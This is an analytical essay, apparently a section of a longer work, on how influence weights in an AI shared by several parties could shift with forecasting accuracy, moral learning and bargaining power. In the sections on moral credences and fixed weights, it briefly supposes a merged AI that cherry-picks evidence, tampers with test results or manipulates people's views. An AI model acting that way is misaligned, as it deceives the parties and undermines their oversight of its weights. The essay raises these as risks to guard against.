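In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot together. The robot is about to see a cake, and it can give the whole cake to either of them or give them half each. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, and each knows what the other thinks.

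If the robot cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

No fixed weights lead the robot to make the bet. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, the weighted sum is $30r$ when Alice gets the cake, $30(1-r)$ when Bob gets it, and 20 when they share it. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore halves it if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if $r$ is higher, and gives it all to Bob if $r$ is lower. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, and the robot could choose between them by colour, but one of the owners would still expect at most 20.

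### The theorem

In the general case, each party has its own prior beliefs, which give a probability to everything the AI might observe. A policy specifies what the AI will do after every possible series of observations. The parties judge policies before the AI starts, each by its own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal by this standard exactly when, for some starting weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the AI always takes the action that maximises

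$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B]$$

where $o$ is everything the AI has observed so far, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability that A's prior beliefs gave to those observations, given what the AI had done. $E_A[U_A]$ is the utility that A would expect from the action, using A's own beliefs updated on the observations.

Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, the formula multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted the observations, and it uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. If A thinks a dam will hold and B thinks it will burst, the AI judges the dam's value to A as if it will hold and its value to B as if it will burst.

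The proof replaces the two parties' problem with a single agent's problem:

1. As with the fixed weighted sum, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex region, so each Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]$ for some weights, with both expectations taken at the start.
2. Imagine a hidden coin that lands heads with probability $w_A$. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts. If it lands tails, the same is true of B. A policy's expected score in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum in step 1, so the same policies are best in both.
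3. An agent in the imaginary problem learns about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads becomes proportional to $w_A P_A(o)$. The agent's best action under the updated probabilities is the one that maximises the formula above.

If both parties have the same prior beliefs, $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are always equal and cancel out of the comparison. The weights then stay constant, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

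Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not specify the starting weights, as Critch noted in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which gave the first version of the result. The parties would still have to base those weights on credence, population, contribution or bargaining power.

### How quickly the weights move

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 90:10. Alice's weight is now above the 2/3 threshold, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If Alice again gives the next observation a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, the weights become about 98.8:1.2.

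The starting weights matter little here, since the robot makes the same bet on the first cake for any starting weight between about 18% and 82% for Alice. A party with a small starting weight could also gain influence quickly. If C started with 1% against a single rival with 99%, three observations that each favoured C by nine to one would raise its weight to 88%.

Small disagreements have the same effect more slowly. Suppose A gives a certain kind of event a probability of 60% each time, B gives it 50%, and it happens 60% of the time. If they start with equal weights, A's weight will typically reach 99% after about 230 observations. An AI that runs a country's power grid could make that many in minutes. Observations can shift the weights even if they don't matter to anyone. Critch and Russell compare the AI to someone who holds the stakes for a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born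 in 1958 or 1959.

Markets can work in the same way, because traders with different beliefs bet against each other. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine which consumers survive in the long run and which end up with practically nothing. Other things being equal, the survivors are those who learn by Bayes' rule and gave the truth some probability at the start. Among these, people with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage. A party to a merger could therefore lose its influence just because it started with a more open mind and took longer to learn.

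### The 2018 experiments

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple grid game in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that 20% of moves send the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

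The agent treats the weights as probabilities in the imaginary coin problem. Desai and colleagues calculated its policy with point-based value iteration, a planning method that finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs instead of for all of them. Their sample contained 331 beliefs.

In the first test the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame eight moves in a row had succeeded, and it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplies the first party's odds by 1/0.8, so eight of them multiply the odds by about six. In the second test the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first party had given failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

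Parties to such a merger should never claim to be certain of anything the AI might observe. A party that is certain and wrong drops to a weight of zero, and it stays there because the rule only multiplies. If the first party had been 99.9% sure that moves succeed, one slip would have cut its odds by a factor of 200, and 24 successful moves in a row would have restored them.

Desai and colleagues also worried that losing parties might want to end the cooperation. They estimated each loser's expected reward at every point on the agent's route by running 100 simulations in the world as that party believed it to be. In the first test, the second party's expected reward was high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, then dropped sharply. In the second test, the first party realised after one move that the agent would never reach its goal.

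The experiments confirm that the rule can be implemented in a program and that a losing party can tell it has lost. They don't test whether that party would leave, because neither party was able to. NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018) asked for tests in more environments, and one reviewer pointed out that the method is planning with known models, not reinforcement learning. The algorithm seems to have received little direct follow-up since.

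### What the parties must know about each other

Critch and Russell make what they call a critical assumption, that the parties know each other's prior beliefs and still disagree. If Bob might have peeked at the cake, Alice should treat his confidence as evidence and change her mind instead of betting against him.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of how much this can matter. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black, look at it and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even or odd. A person who draws a white ball is 95% confident that the other drew a black one, which would make the total one, and so says "odd". But if both say "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so once they hear each other's answers, they will realise that the total is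 two, which is even.

Critch also suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's private information, but leaves open how to arrange this.

The theorem also doesn't give parties a reason to state their beliefs honestly, although one of the NIPS reviewers thought it removed the problem of cheating because each party benefits from supplying an accurate model of the world. In the cake example, suppose Bob is honest but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights become 83:17 and Alice gets all of it. If it is green, they become 36:64, which leaves Bob just below the 2/3 threshold, so the robot halves the cake. By hiding her confidence, Alice still gets the whole cake if she is right and keeps half if she is wrong.

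The table shows what Alice and Bob each expect, judged by their real beliefs and starting from equal weights.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by claiming 50%, whatever the other does, but if both do so, the weights don't change and the gain from betting disappears. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and it seems a serious one. Parties who could verify each other's beliefs would avoid the problem, but states often keep their real forecasts closely guarded.

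### Agreement that rests on opposed beliefs

Even with honest parties, the bet may not be a good idea. Alice and Bob agree to it only because they disagree about the colour, and they can't both be right. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the old way of life, while the other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason for or against building the bridge.

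*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5. If each is at least 85% sure that he will win, both want to fight. The ordinary Pareto principle then ranks the duel above peace, although on any single estimate of their chances, at least one of them is making a serious mistake.

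Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for such deals. Everyone must prefer the deal, and there must be some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The cake bet fails because no such belief exists. If both owners thought that the cake was red with probability $p$, Alice would expect $30p$ and Bob $30(1-p)$. These add up to 30, so they can't both be above the 20 that each would get from an even split. The bet also reduces the total value, since two halves are worth 40 together and a whole cake is worth 30 to its winner.

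Other deals pass even though the parties disagree. In another example from the same paper, an inventor is 90% sure that her company will succeed, and an investor who gives it only a 30% chance still wants to pay for half of it. The purpose of the deal is to share a risk, so either belief would justify it for both of them.

A merger can pass this test while containing bets that fail it. In Forethought's model of the United States and China, both countries gain from an equal split even when they agree about the odds. A rule that later shifts weight to the better forecaster adds a bet that each country accepts because it expects to win.

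Parties could adopt other revision rules for equally bad reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps choosing a voting rule for an amendment. Each believes that more than two thirds of the voters are on its side, so both support requiring a two-thirds majority. Similarly, A, B and C might all sign a rule that reweights them by population because each expects to grow fastest. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds that agreement can be spurious even when people accept the same set of possible beliefs.

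The best argument for allowing the bets anyway is that they might make a merger possible. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying a robot of their own. No fixed weights would satisfy them both, but the bet would. Critch and Russell hope that more attractive terms for shared AI will help nations avoid an arms race, and avoiding one could be worth far more than the bet wastes. But the argument holds only if the loser stays in the merger. If the cake were red, Bob would get nothing, and he would leave if he could still get 22 on his own.

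### Separate weights for forecasts and values

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's method uses the parties' forecasts without betting on them. It requires the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the options' probabilities. This condition holds exactly when the group's beliefs and utility function are each a weighted combination of its members'.

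With equal weights, the robot would think the cake has a 50% chance of being red. It would value the bet at 15 and the even split at 20, so it would cut the cake in half. If it saw that the cake was red, it would update its combined beliefs by Bayes' rule and rely on Alice's model of the world nine times as much as Bob's, but her utility would still count for half.

Accuracy then gives a party more influence over the AI's forecasts but not over its goals. This seems a better default for a merged AI, because skill at predicting cakes or elections is a poor reason to give someone's values more weight, unless observations can also be evidence about moral questions. However, Alice and Bob each expect only 20 under this default, whereas a bet would let each expect 27.

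The design also departs from the full Pareto principle, as any design with a single set of beliefs must. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that when members' beliefs differ, a group with one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome can respect every unanimous preference only by making someone a dictator. The paper proves a similar result for groups with more flexible preferences. Critch and Russell's AI avoids the dictatorship because the imaginary coin ties beliefs and values together, so the AI has no beliefs about the world that are separate from the question of whose goals to serve.

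Combining beliefs doesn't solve the problem of private information. In the urn example, both people give "even" a probability of 5%, so their average is also 5%, but the number is certainly even. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the weaker Pareto condition can likewise conflict with what everyone would prefer after sharing what they know. The parties should therefore exchange information before the AI combines their forecasts.

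### Floors under the weights

Parties who still want accuracy to affect the weights could set a floor on each party's weight. This works badly in the cake example. With a floor below 1/3, the winner's weight can still rise above 2/3, and then the loser gets no cake. With a floor above 1/3, the robot always halves the cake, and each owner's expected utility drops from 27 to 20. A floor can't give the loser a small piece, because the robot can only give each person all, half or none of the cake.

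A floor is more useful when the AI can divide resources finely and the parties have diminishing returns. With logarithmic utilities, as in Forethought's model, each party's share equals its weight. The table shows the result of one bet when the parties start with equal weights and hold the same beliefs as before. The last two columns give the guaranteed share that each party would value as much as the bet.

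| Floor | Winner's and loser's shares | Value by each party's own belief | Value if both colours are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 10% | 72% | 30% |
| 20% | 80%, 20% | 70% | 40% |
| 30% | 70%, 30% | 64% | 46% |
| 40% | 60%, 40% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

A floor of 20% doubles the loser's share and lowers each party's own estimate of the deal's value by less than three percentage points. The reduction grows as the AI observes more. If the AI sees two cakes before dividing anything, each party values the deal at 84% without a floor and 72% with the 20% floor.

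Whether this is a real loss depends on whose beliefs we use to judge it. Two parties can't each hold 84% of the same resources, so they would never have had part of what they think they would give up. If both colours are equally likely, every increase in the floor makes both parties better off, until they share the resources equally. But if one party is the better forecaster, a floor takes away resources that party would have won.

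Economists have made a similar case for limiting trades that rest on different beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which borrowing limits and other restrictions on financial markets are desirable. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler summarise its criterion as judging an option by the lowest expected utility that anyone gets under any of the beliefs considered. If those beliefs range from a 10% to a 90% chance of red, the cake bet scores 3 and the even split scores 20.

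A treaty with a floor would also have to specify what happens when a losing party starts to predict well again. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and a floor of 20%. Two observations each favour Alice by nine to one, and a third favours Bob by nine to one. If the AI keeps the original score and applies the floor only when it acts, the third observation moves the score from 98.8:1.2 to 90:10, and Bob stays at the floor. If it instead resets the score to 80:20 each time the floor applies, the third observation raises Bob to 69%, even though he has been right once and wrong twice. Keeping the original score is therefore the better choice.

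Floors can sometimes improve the AI's forecasts too. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and A always predicts 80% while B always predicts 40%. B's predictions fit the observations slightly better, so B eventually gets nearly all the weight and the AI acts as if the chance were 40%. Averaging the two predictions equally would have given the correct 60%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about markets, which lose the benefit of balancing opposite biases when they select the most accurate trader. To keep that benefit, the parties need a floor under the weight of each party's forecasts. They could have one even if the weights on their values never changed.

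## Changing weights as moral views change

Weights could also depend on what the parties learn about morality, instead of how well they predict facts. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which launched AI as a research field, had produced an AI with the values of its time. If people had used that AI as widely as they use language models now, it would still be holding society to views that most people today would call repressive.

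Suppose A, B and C set their first weights by credence. If they later change their minds about which moral view is correct, those weights will be out of date. Newberry and Ord mostly set this problem aside. Their parliament is already in session whenever a hard decision comes up, with the credences settled, so they have little need to consider when "moral elections are held". A merged AI that runs for decades would need to decide when to update its weights.

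### One bargain or many

The parties could reallocate the seats before every decision. The weights would then always match current credences, but delegates could no longer trade across time. If B's delegates give way this year in return for support from A's delegates next year, A's delegates may have too few seats by then to keep their promise. Both sides would lose trades like the one in Lloyd's example that raised two theories' scores from 750 to 1,100. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that treats narrow decisions separately can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series.

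The alternative is a single bargain at the start that covers every future decision. Newberry and Ord think this would remove the problem in theory but be too complex to work in practice. Moral learning adds to the complexity, because the delegates would also have to agree on what to do after every possible change in the credences. If the parties hold ten reviews, and each review could favour any of three views, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible histories.

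Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with well-defined options and significant moral stakes. That advice is reasonable for one person, but A, B and C would argue about which decisions qualified. They could instead allocate seats by current credences and record each trade as a debt that remains after a reweighting. Views that everyone has abandoned might then keep their influence for a long time.

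### Trading votes across possible universes

Dai described an extreme case of this in 2014. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support a practically unlimited amount of computation or only about 10<sup>120</sup> operations. Tom agrees to give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller kind, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Tom accepts these lopsided terms because, by his standards, money could do vastly more good in the larger universe.

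Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same trade with votes. Those who care most about enormous futures would give up their votes in a small universe to gain votes in a large one. Physicists' best guess is now that our universe is the small kind, so those delegates would have lost their influence over the world we seem to live in. Dai still cared about the far future and didn't know whether to act as if the delegates had made this deal. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument.

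One person can decide that an imaginary deal never happened, but the delegates in a merged AI could make a real one. In this example, a moral view loses all its power because of one fact about physics, even though nobody's moral credences change. If the parties later became more confident in that view, the treaty would have to specify whether the view got new seats or stayed bound by its earlier deal.

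### Whether old bargains should bind

Lloyd argues that people should not be governed by the "dead hand" of their past evidence or credences. In one of Lloyd's examples, a donor has equal credence in two theories, A and B. The donor has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. B's preferred use of the later money would be terrible by A's standards, so the two theories strike a bargain that works as insurance for A. All the spending now follows B's preferences, and in exchange, if the later money arrives, about 25 of B's 50 units will be spent as A prefers.

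If the money does arrive, Lloyd thinks the donor should then follow the deal that A and B would have made had they known it was coming, because A should not benefit from the donor's earlier ignorance. In that deal, B gives up only about 5 units instead of 25.

Real parties would have trouble with this rule. By A's scoring, no deal is worth 0 on average, and the original deal is worth about 36. If A pays for the insurance and B's payment then shrinks to 5 units, the deal is worth about −33. A party that expected this would refuse to sign. The theories in Lloyd's model sign anyway, because Lloyd stipulates that they expect contracts about the future to be strictly enforced.

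The donor treats changes in moral credence the same way. At each new decision, the donor works out what the theories would have agreed to if the donor had always held today's credences and evidence. If the donor's credence in theory A falls to zero after A has given up resources in a trade, A gets nothing in return. That seems right for one person who has stopped believing a theory, since nobody owes a theory anything, but it is much harder to justify to a country that has already kept its side of a bargain.

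### When delegates would accept a moral test

It might seem that no delegate would ever vote to let its own weight change. In fact, delegates who are certain of their own views can all welcome it. Suppose A's view and B's view each have 50% credence, and the parties can run a test that identifies the correct view 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the view that the test favours rises to 80% and the other falls to 20%. If A's view is correct, its average credence after the test is

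$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

A's delegates are sure that their view is correct, so they expect its weight to rise from 50% to 68%. B's delegates expect the same for theirs. If the delegates instead used the AI's 50:50 credences to predict the test result, each side would expect its view's weight to stay at 50% on average.

This works for any test whose reliability everyone accepts. If a view's credence is $c$ before the test and $\pi$ after it, then

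$$E[\pi \mid \text{the view is correct}] = \frac{E[\pi^2]}{c} \ge c$$

The inequality holds because the average of $\pi$ is $c$, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. Small parties can gain a lot. For example, if C's view starts at 10%, C expects the same test to raise it to about 25%.

Parties who dislike risk can agree too. With logarithmic utilities, A values the gamble between 80% and 20% as much as a guaranteed 61%, which is still more than it has now.

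Lloyd gives a similar example with an infallible oracle. Two theories have 100 units to spend. Each scores 10 points per unit spent on its own favourite good, −10 per unit spent on the other's favourite, and 9 per unit spent on a compromise. Without the oracle, they choose the compromise and score 900 each. Each theory is certain that the oracle would endorse it and raise its score to 1,000, so each would give up as much as 100 points to consult the oracle.

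However, the theory that the oracle rejects drops from 900 to −1,000. A party must be at least 95% sure of winning for even a free consultation to be worthwhile. Real parties have doubts and would often prefer the compromise.

The agreement also resembles the bet on the colour of the cake, since A and B can't both be right to expect 68%. Parties have a better reason to accept the test if they want the AI to act on whichever view is correct. With credences of 50:50, following the test gives the AI an 80% chance of acting on the correct view, compared with 50% without the test. That reason doesn't depend on A and B holding opposite beliefs.

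### When parties disagree about moral evidence

The calculation assumes that both parties think the test is right 80% of the time. Parties rarely agree like this on how reliable a moral test is. A might trust careful argument about imaginary cases, while B trusts a long religious tradition and thinks philosophers' arguments favour A whether or not A is right.

The table shows what B expects from a test that the treaty treats as 80% reliable, depending on how likely B thinks the test is to favour B's view. The last column gives the guaranteed weight that B would value as much as taking the test if B had logarithmic utility.

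| B's estimate of the chance that the test favours B | B's expected weight | Equally good guaranteed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 61% |
| 65% | 59% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 26% |

B currently has 50% of the weight. If B cares only about its average weight, it should accept the test when it thinks it has at least an even chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, it needs about a 66% chance.

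A and B could compromise by running two tests, one that A trusts and one that B trusts, and treating both as 80% reliable. Suppose each party thinks its own test has an 80% chance of favouring its view and the other party's test has an 80% chance of going against it. The tests will then probably cancel out, and each party expects an average weight of exactly 50%. With logarithmic utilities, however, each would value this gamble only as much as a guaranteed weight of 39%, so both would be much better off leaving the weights alone.

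Parties therefore need to agree on what counts as moral evidence before they use it to change their weights. They may find it easier to agree on a method than on values, but a party that can predict which method favours its values will probably argue for that method.

### Changing credences as little as possible

Once the parties accept some new moral evidence, they still need a rule for how far it should move each view. One option comes from statistics: adopt the credences that fit the new evidence and otherwise differ as little as possible from the old ones. The usual measure of difference is relative entropy,

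$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the old credence in view $i$ and $q_i$ is the new one.

Suppose A, B and C start with 50%, 30% and 20%, and the parties agree that new arguments justify 40% for C. The smallest change, measured by relative entropy, keeps A and B in their old ratio of 5:3, which gives them 37.5% and 22.5%. The relative entropy is then about 0.105. Taking all 20 points from A would raise it to 0.124, and nothing in the new arguments justifies singling A out.

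This rule stops anyone from using a discovery about C to justify changing the relative weights of A and B. It also preserves uncertainty, since no view loses more credence than the evidence requires. Ordinary Bayesian updating is a special case. As with weights based on predictions, a view that starts with zero weight stays at zero.

The rule does not determine what counts as moral evidence. Candidates include reports of suffering, thought experiments, research on consciousness and the preferences people express. It also does not prevent someone from choosing which evidence the AI sees. An AI aiming for a particular result could collect only the arguments that support it, and every update would still look mathematically correct.

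For protection, the parties could have independent groups check the evidence and keep a public log of every update, with earlier versions that they can restore. They could separate the part of the system that revises the weights from the part that acts on them. They could also forbid some changes outright, such as taking away people's existing rights or making future revisions impossible. Each of these rules would contain moral judgements, so A, B and C would have to negotiate them as carefully as the first weights.

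### Wagers on moral questions

Forethought suggests that parties instead stake resources on the answer to a moral question. In its example, Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. They agree there is a 10% chance that a totalist view, which judges outcomes by total wellbeing, turns out to be roughly correct. Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good in that case, while Ben values each unit the same either way.

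Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if totalism is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava's expected score rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's rises from 50 to 50.4. If these units were weights in a merged AI, Ava would have all the weight if totalism proved correct. Otherwise, Ben would have 56% and Ava 44%.

This is Dai's trade with a moral question in place of a question about physics. Unlike the bet on the cake, it makes both parties better off even though they agree about the odds. It also moves influence towards people who would act on the moral view that proves correct. Ava can at most roughly double her influence by trading with one partner of equal wealth. In a large market she could multiply it by at most about 10, however high the stakes, because the outcome she cares about has a probability of one in ten.

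Forethought proposes that the parties agree in advance on the wording of the question, a date and an AI arbiter to declare who won. The arbiter would first have to pass tests of its fairness and rigour, and it could cancel the wager if it reached no clear conclusion. A, B and C would have to negotiate to find an arbiter they all trust.

Forethought mainly worries that people will make such deals before they understand what they are giving up. It compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A small party like C could likewise trade away its weight for too little.

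Two of Forethought's safeguards would suit a merger. A later AI could void a deal that was unreasonable given what the parties knew when they made it, though the parties would need to stop losers from using this to escape deals that went badly through ordinary bad luck. The parties could also cap stakes, for example at 10% of what each party owns. With that cap, Ben could sell only 5 of his 50 units. At the same price, Ava's expected score would rise by about 9% instead of 91%, but Ben would keep a weight of 45 even if he lost. The cap removes most of the gain, but it seems worth having when the loser would otherwise have no say in an AI that controls nearly everything.

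### Following people's values as they change

Both of these methods try to learn which moral view is correct. Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment has the more modest aim of keeping an AI in line with what people currently value, without the cost of retraining it. The system works in three stages:

1. It learns a small set of scoring functions from many people's choices between pairs of answers. A short list of numbers then describes each person's values, according to how much that person cares about each function.
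2. When the AI faces a question, it writes several possible answers. A jury of models, each based on one person's values, ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The system works out their numbers, using the same scoring functions, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The resource-intensive learning happens only once, in the first stage. Freedman tested the design on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) in place of learned scoring functions. From 20 comparisons by each simulated person, the system predicted that person's choice between two new answers with 91% accuracy for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st.

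Freedman then drew 200 random juries of 30 for each century, and 200 mixed juries with ten jurors from each century. The juries voted on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. In seven of the nine combinations of century and question, single-century juries most often chose the same answer under every rule. The mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions. When they voted on women's rights by plurality or instant runoff, they usually chose an answer that God had set men over women. Under the Borda rule or Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head victories, they usually supported votes for women who had done war work, even though each century still had a third of the seats.

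These results come from invented people. Freedman chose each century's values by hand and notes that the winners for uniform juries largely follow from those choices. The simulated 20th-century juries most often favoured having the state punish witches, so they are a poor guide to the real 20th century. But the test shows that the system can recover a simulated person's values from a few comparisons.

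Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can fall behind the population. Suppose the jury includes everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ rounds, and the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round. Then

$$\text{tracking error} \le \text{fitting error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Fitting error comes from misjudging individual jurors, and sampling error from having too few of them. The last term measures how out of date the jury is. With a window of five rounds, this term is at most twice the largest change in a single round. A shorter window reduces it but leaves fewer jurors, and sampling error falls slowly as jurors are added. With six moral concerns, Freedman's estimate implies that halving sampling error could take more than 32 times as many jurors.

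A merged AI could use this design to revise its weights regularly, but the parties would first have to decide whom to recruit as jurors. Drawing them at random from everyone would amount to weighting by headcount. The scoring functions are also fixed, so if people came to care about something the functions don't capture, perhaps the welfare of digital minds, new jurors could express it only as a mixture of the old concerns. The bound would not reveal this problem, because it measures values only in terms of those functions.

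### The case for fixed weights

Freedman's method treats all changes in values alike, whether progress or decline. If people returned to 16th-century values, the jury would too. Any rule that changes weights in response to moral opinion has some version of this problem, which is the main reason to consider keeping the weights fixed.

Weights can drift without anyone intending it. Suppose views A and B start at 50:50, and the weights are updated using a test assumed to be 80% reliable but no better than a coin toss. Each result multiplies the odds by four in favor of one view or the other. After nine such tests, there is a 51% chance that one view has more than 98% of the weight. Limiting each change to five percentage points would reduce the typical movement over the nine tests to about 15 points, but it would also slow real learning. Nine tests that really were 80% reliable would raise the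 correct view's weight by only 27 points on average, to 77%.

Manipulation is more dangerous because it favors one side. Suppose the test works but A can secretly reverse some of the results that go against A. If B's view is correct, B still expects to gain from the test as long as A reverses fewer than 37.5% of those results. Above that, B would do better with fixed weights. B may have no way to estimate how often A would succeed, and the merged AI might tamper with the results itself if it has a stake in the outcome.

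Persuasion is harder to rule out, since changing people's minds is also how moral progress happens. If an AI convinces most of B's people that A's view is right, it may have given them a good argument or exploited a weakness in how they think. A survey taken afterwards would give the same result in both cases. If weights follow opinion, either method would raise a party's weight, so each party would have a reason to use whichever was easier.

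On the other side, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humanity should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. According to the essay, this would be much better than locking in current values, provided the AIs are already aligned, coherent and well tested. That condition is demanding, and the dangers above are greatest when the parties can't tell whether the AI meets it.

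Fixed weights don't have to lock in current values, however, if they belong to the parties instead of to particular moral views. Suppose A, B and C have fixed weights of 50, 30 and 20, and B comes to accept C's view. B can tell its delegates to support that view, which then has 50% of the weight even though no party's weight has changed. A stubborn party would keep its influence however bad its arguments were, and a manipulator could still try to change B's mind. But nobody could take weight from B by persuading an arbiter or rigging a test, so fixed party weights seem the safer default until the parties have a moral test they all trust.

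## Changing weights as the parties' power changes

Fixed weights can fail if a party becomes strong enough to do better by leaving. Economists have studied the same problem among people who share risks without a court to enforce their promises, such as farmers who help each other after bad harvests. They conclude that the partners should keep the shares fixed until someone would be better off leaving, and then raise that person's share just enough to keep them in.

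### The smallest change that keeps a party in

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) proves a rule for how the division between two partners changes. At any time, each partner has a lowest share it would accept rather than leave, given what it expects later. These two limits set the range of divisions that keep both partners in. The current division changes only if it falls outside that range, and then it moves to the nearest edge.

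Suppose A and B have logarithmic utilities, so that each party's share of the resources equals its weight, and they start at 60:40.

| Year | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Shares (A:B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 60:40 |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 50:50 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 50:50 |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 55:45 |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 55:45 |

In year 2, B's outside option improves, perhaps because B finds a cheap way to build its own AI, and B now needs a 50% share to do as well by staying as by leaving. In year 3 the advantage disappears, but B keeps its 50%. The shares don't change again until year 4, when A could do better by leaving than by staying with its 50%.

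*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2009) describes the same rule in terms of weights. The planner, here the merged AI, maximises a weighted sum and adds to a party's weight whenever that party is about to leave. Weights of 60 and 40 become 60 and 60 in year 2, then about 73 and 60 in year 4.

B keeps its larger share because a lasting increase persuades it to stay at the least loss to A. Suppose B would stay for two years in return for 50% in each, and both parties value the two years equally. If B's share went back to 40% in the second year, B would need 62.5% in the first. A would then get 37.5% followed by 60%, which it values as much as a steady 47.4%, so A is better off letting B have 50% in both years. In year 3, A would like to return to 60:40, but B has no reason to agree, and A can't credibly threaten to leave while half is more than it could get outside.

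The rule also gives a party no credit for its earlier position. A would get 55% in year 4 even if B had previously held 60%.

With more than two parties, those who aren't about to leave give up weight in proportion to what they hold. If A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20%, and C needs 28% to stay, A and B each give up a tenth of their weight and end up with 45% and 27%.

### Comparing the rule with its alternatives

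Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide every year, and a coin toss decides which of them is strong that year. Outside the merger, the strong party would get 90 units and the weak one 10. For each of three revision rules, the table shows the steady share that each party would value as much as its prospects under that rule before the coin toss.

| Revision rule | If next year matters 90% as much as this year | If next year matters half as much |
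|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate every year according to strength | 30% | 30% |
| Keep 50:50 whatever happens | 50% | 30%, because the merger breaks up |
| Make the smallest change that keeps both in | 50% | 49.8% |

Constant renegotiation exposes both parties to swings that the merger could have protected them from. Permanent 50:50 weights remove the swings, but the strong party has to give up 40 units now for steadier shares later, which it will accept only if next year matters to it at least 53.5% as much as this year. If next year matters only half as much, the smallest-change rule gives the strong party about 54% and the weak one 46%. This small concession keeps almost all the benefit of merging. If next year matters less than 20% as much as this year, no arrangement improves on yearly renegotiation.

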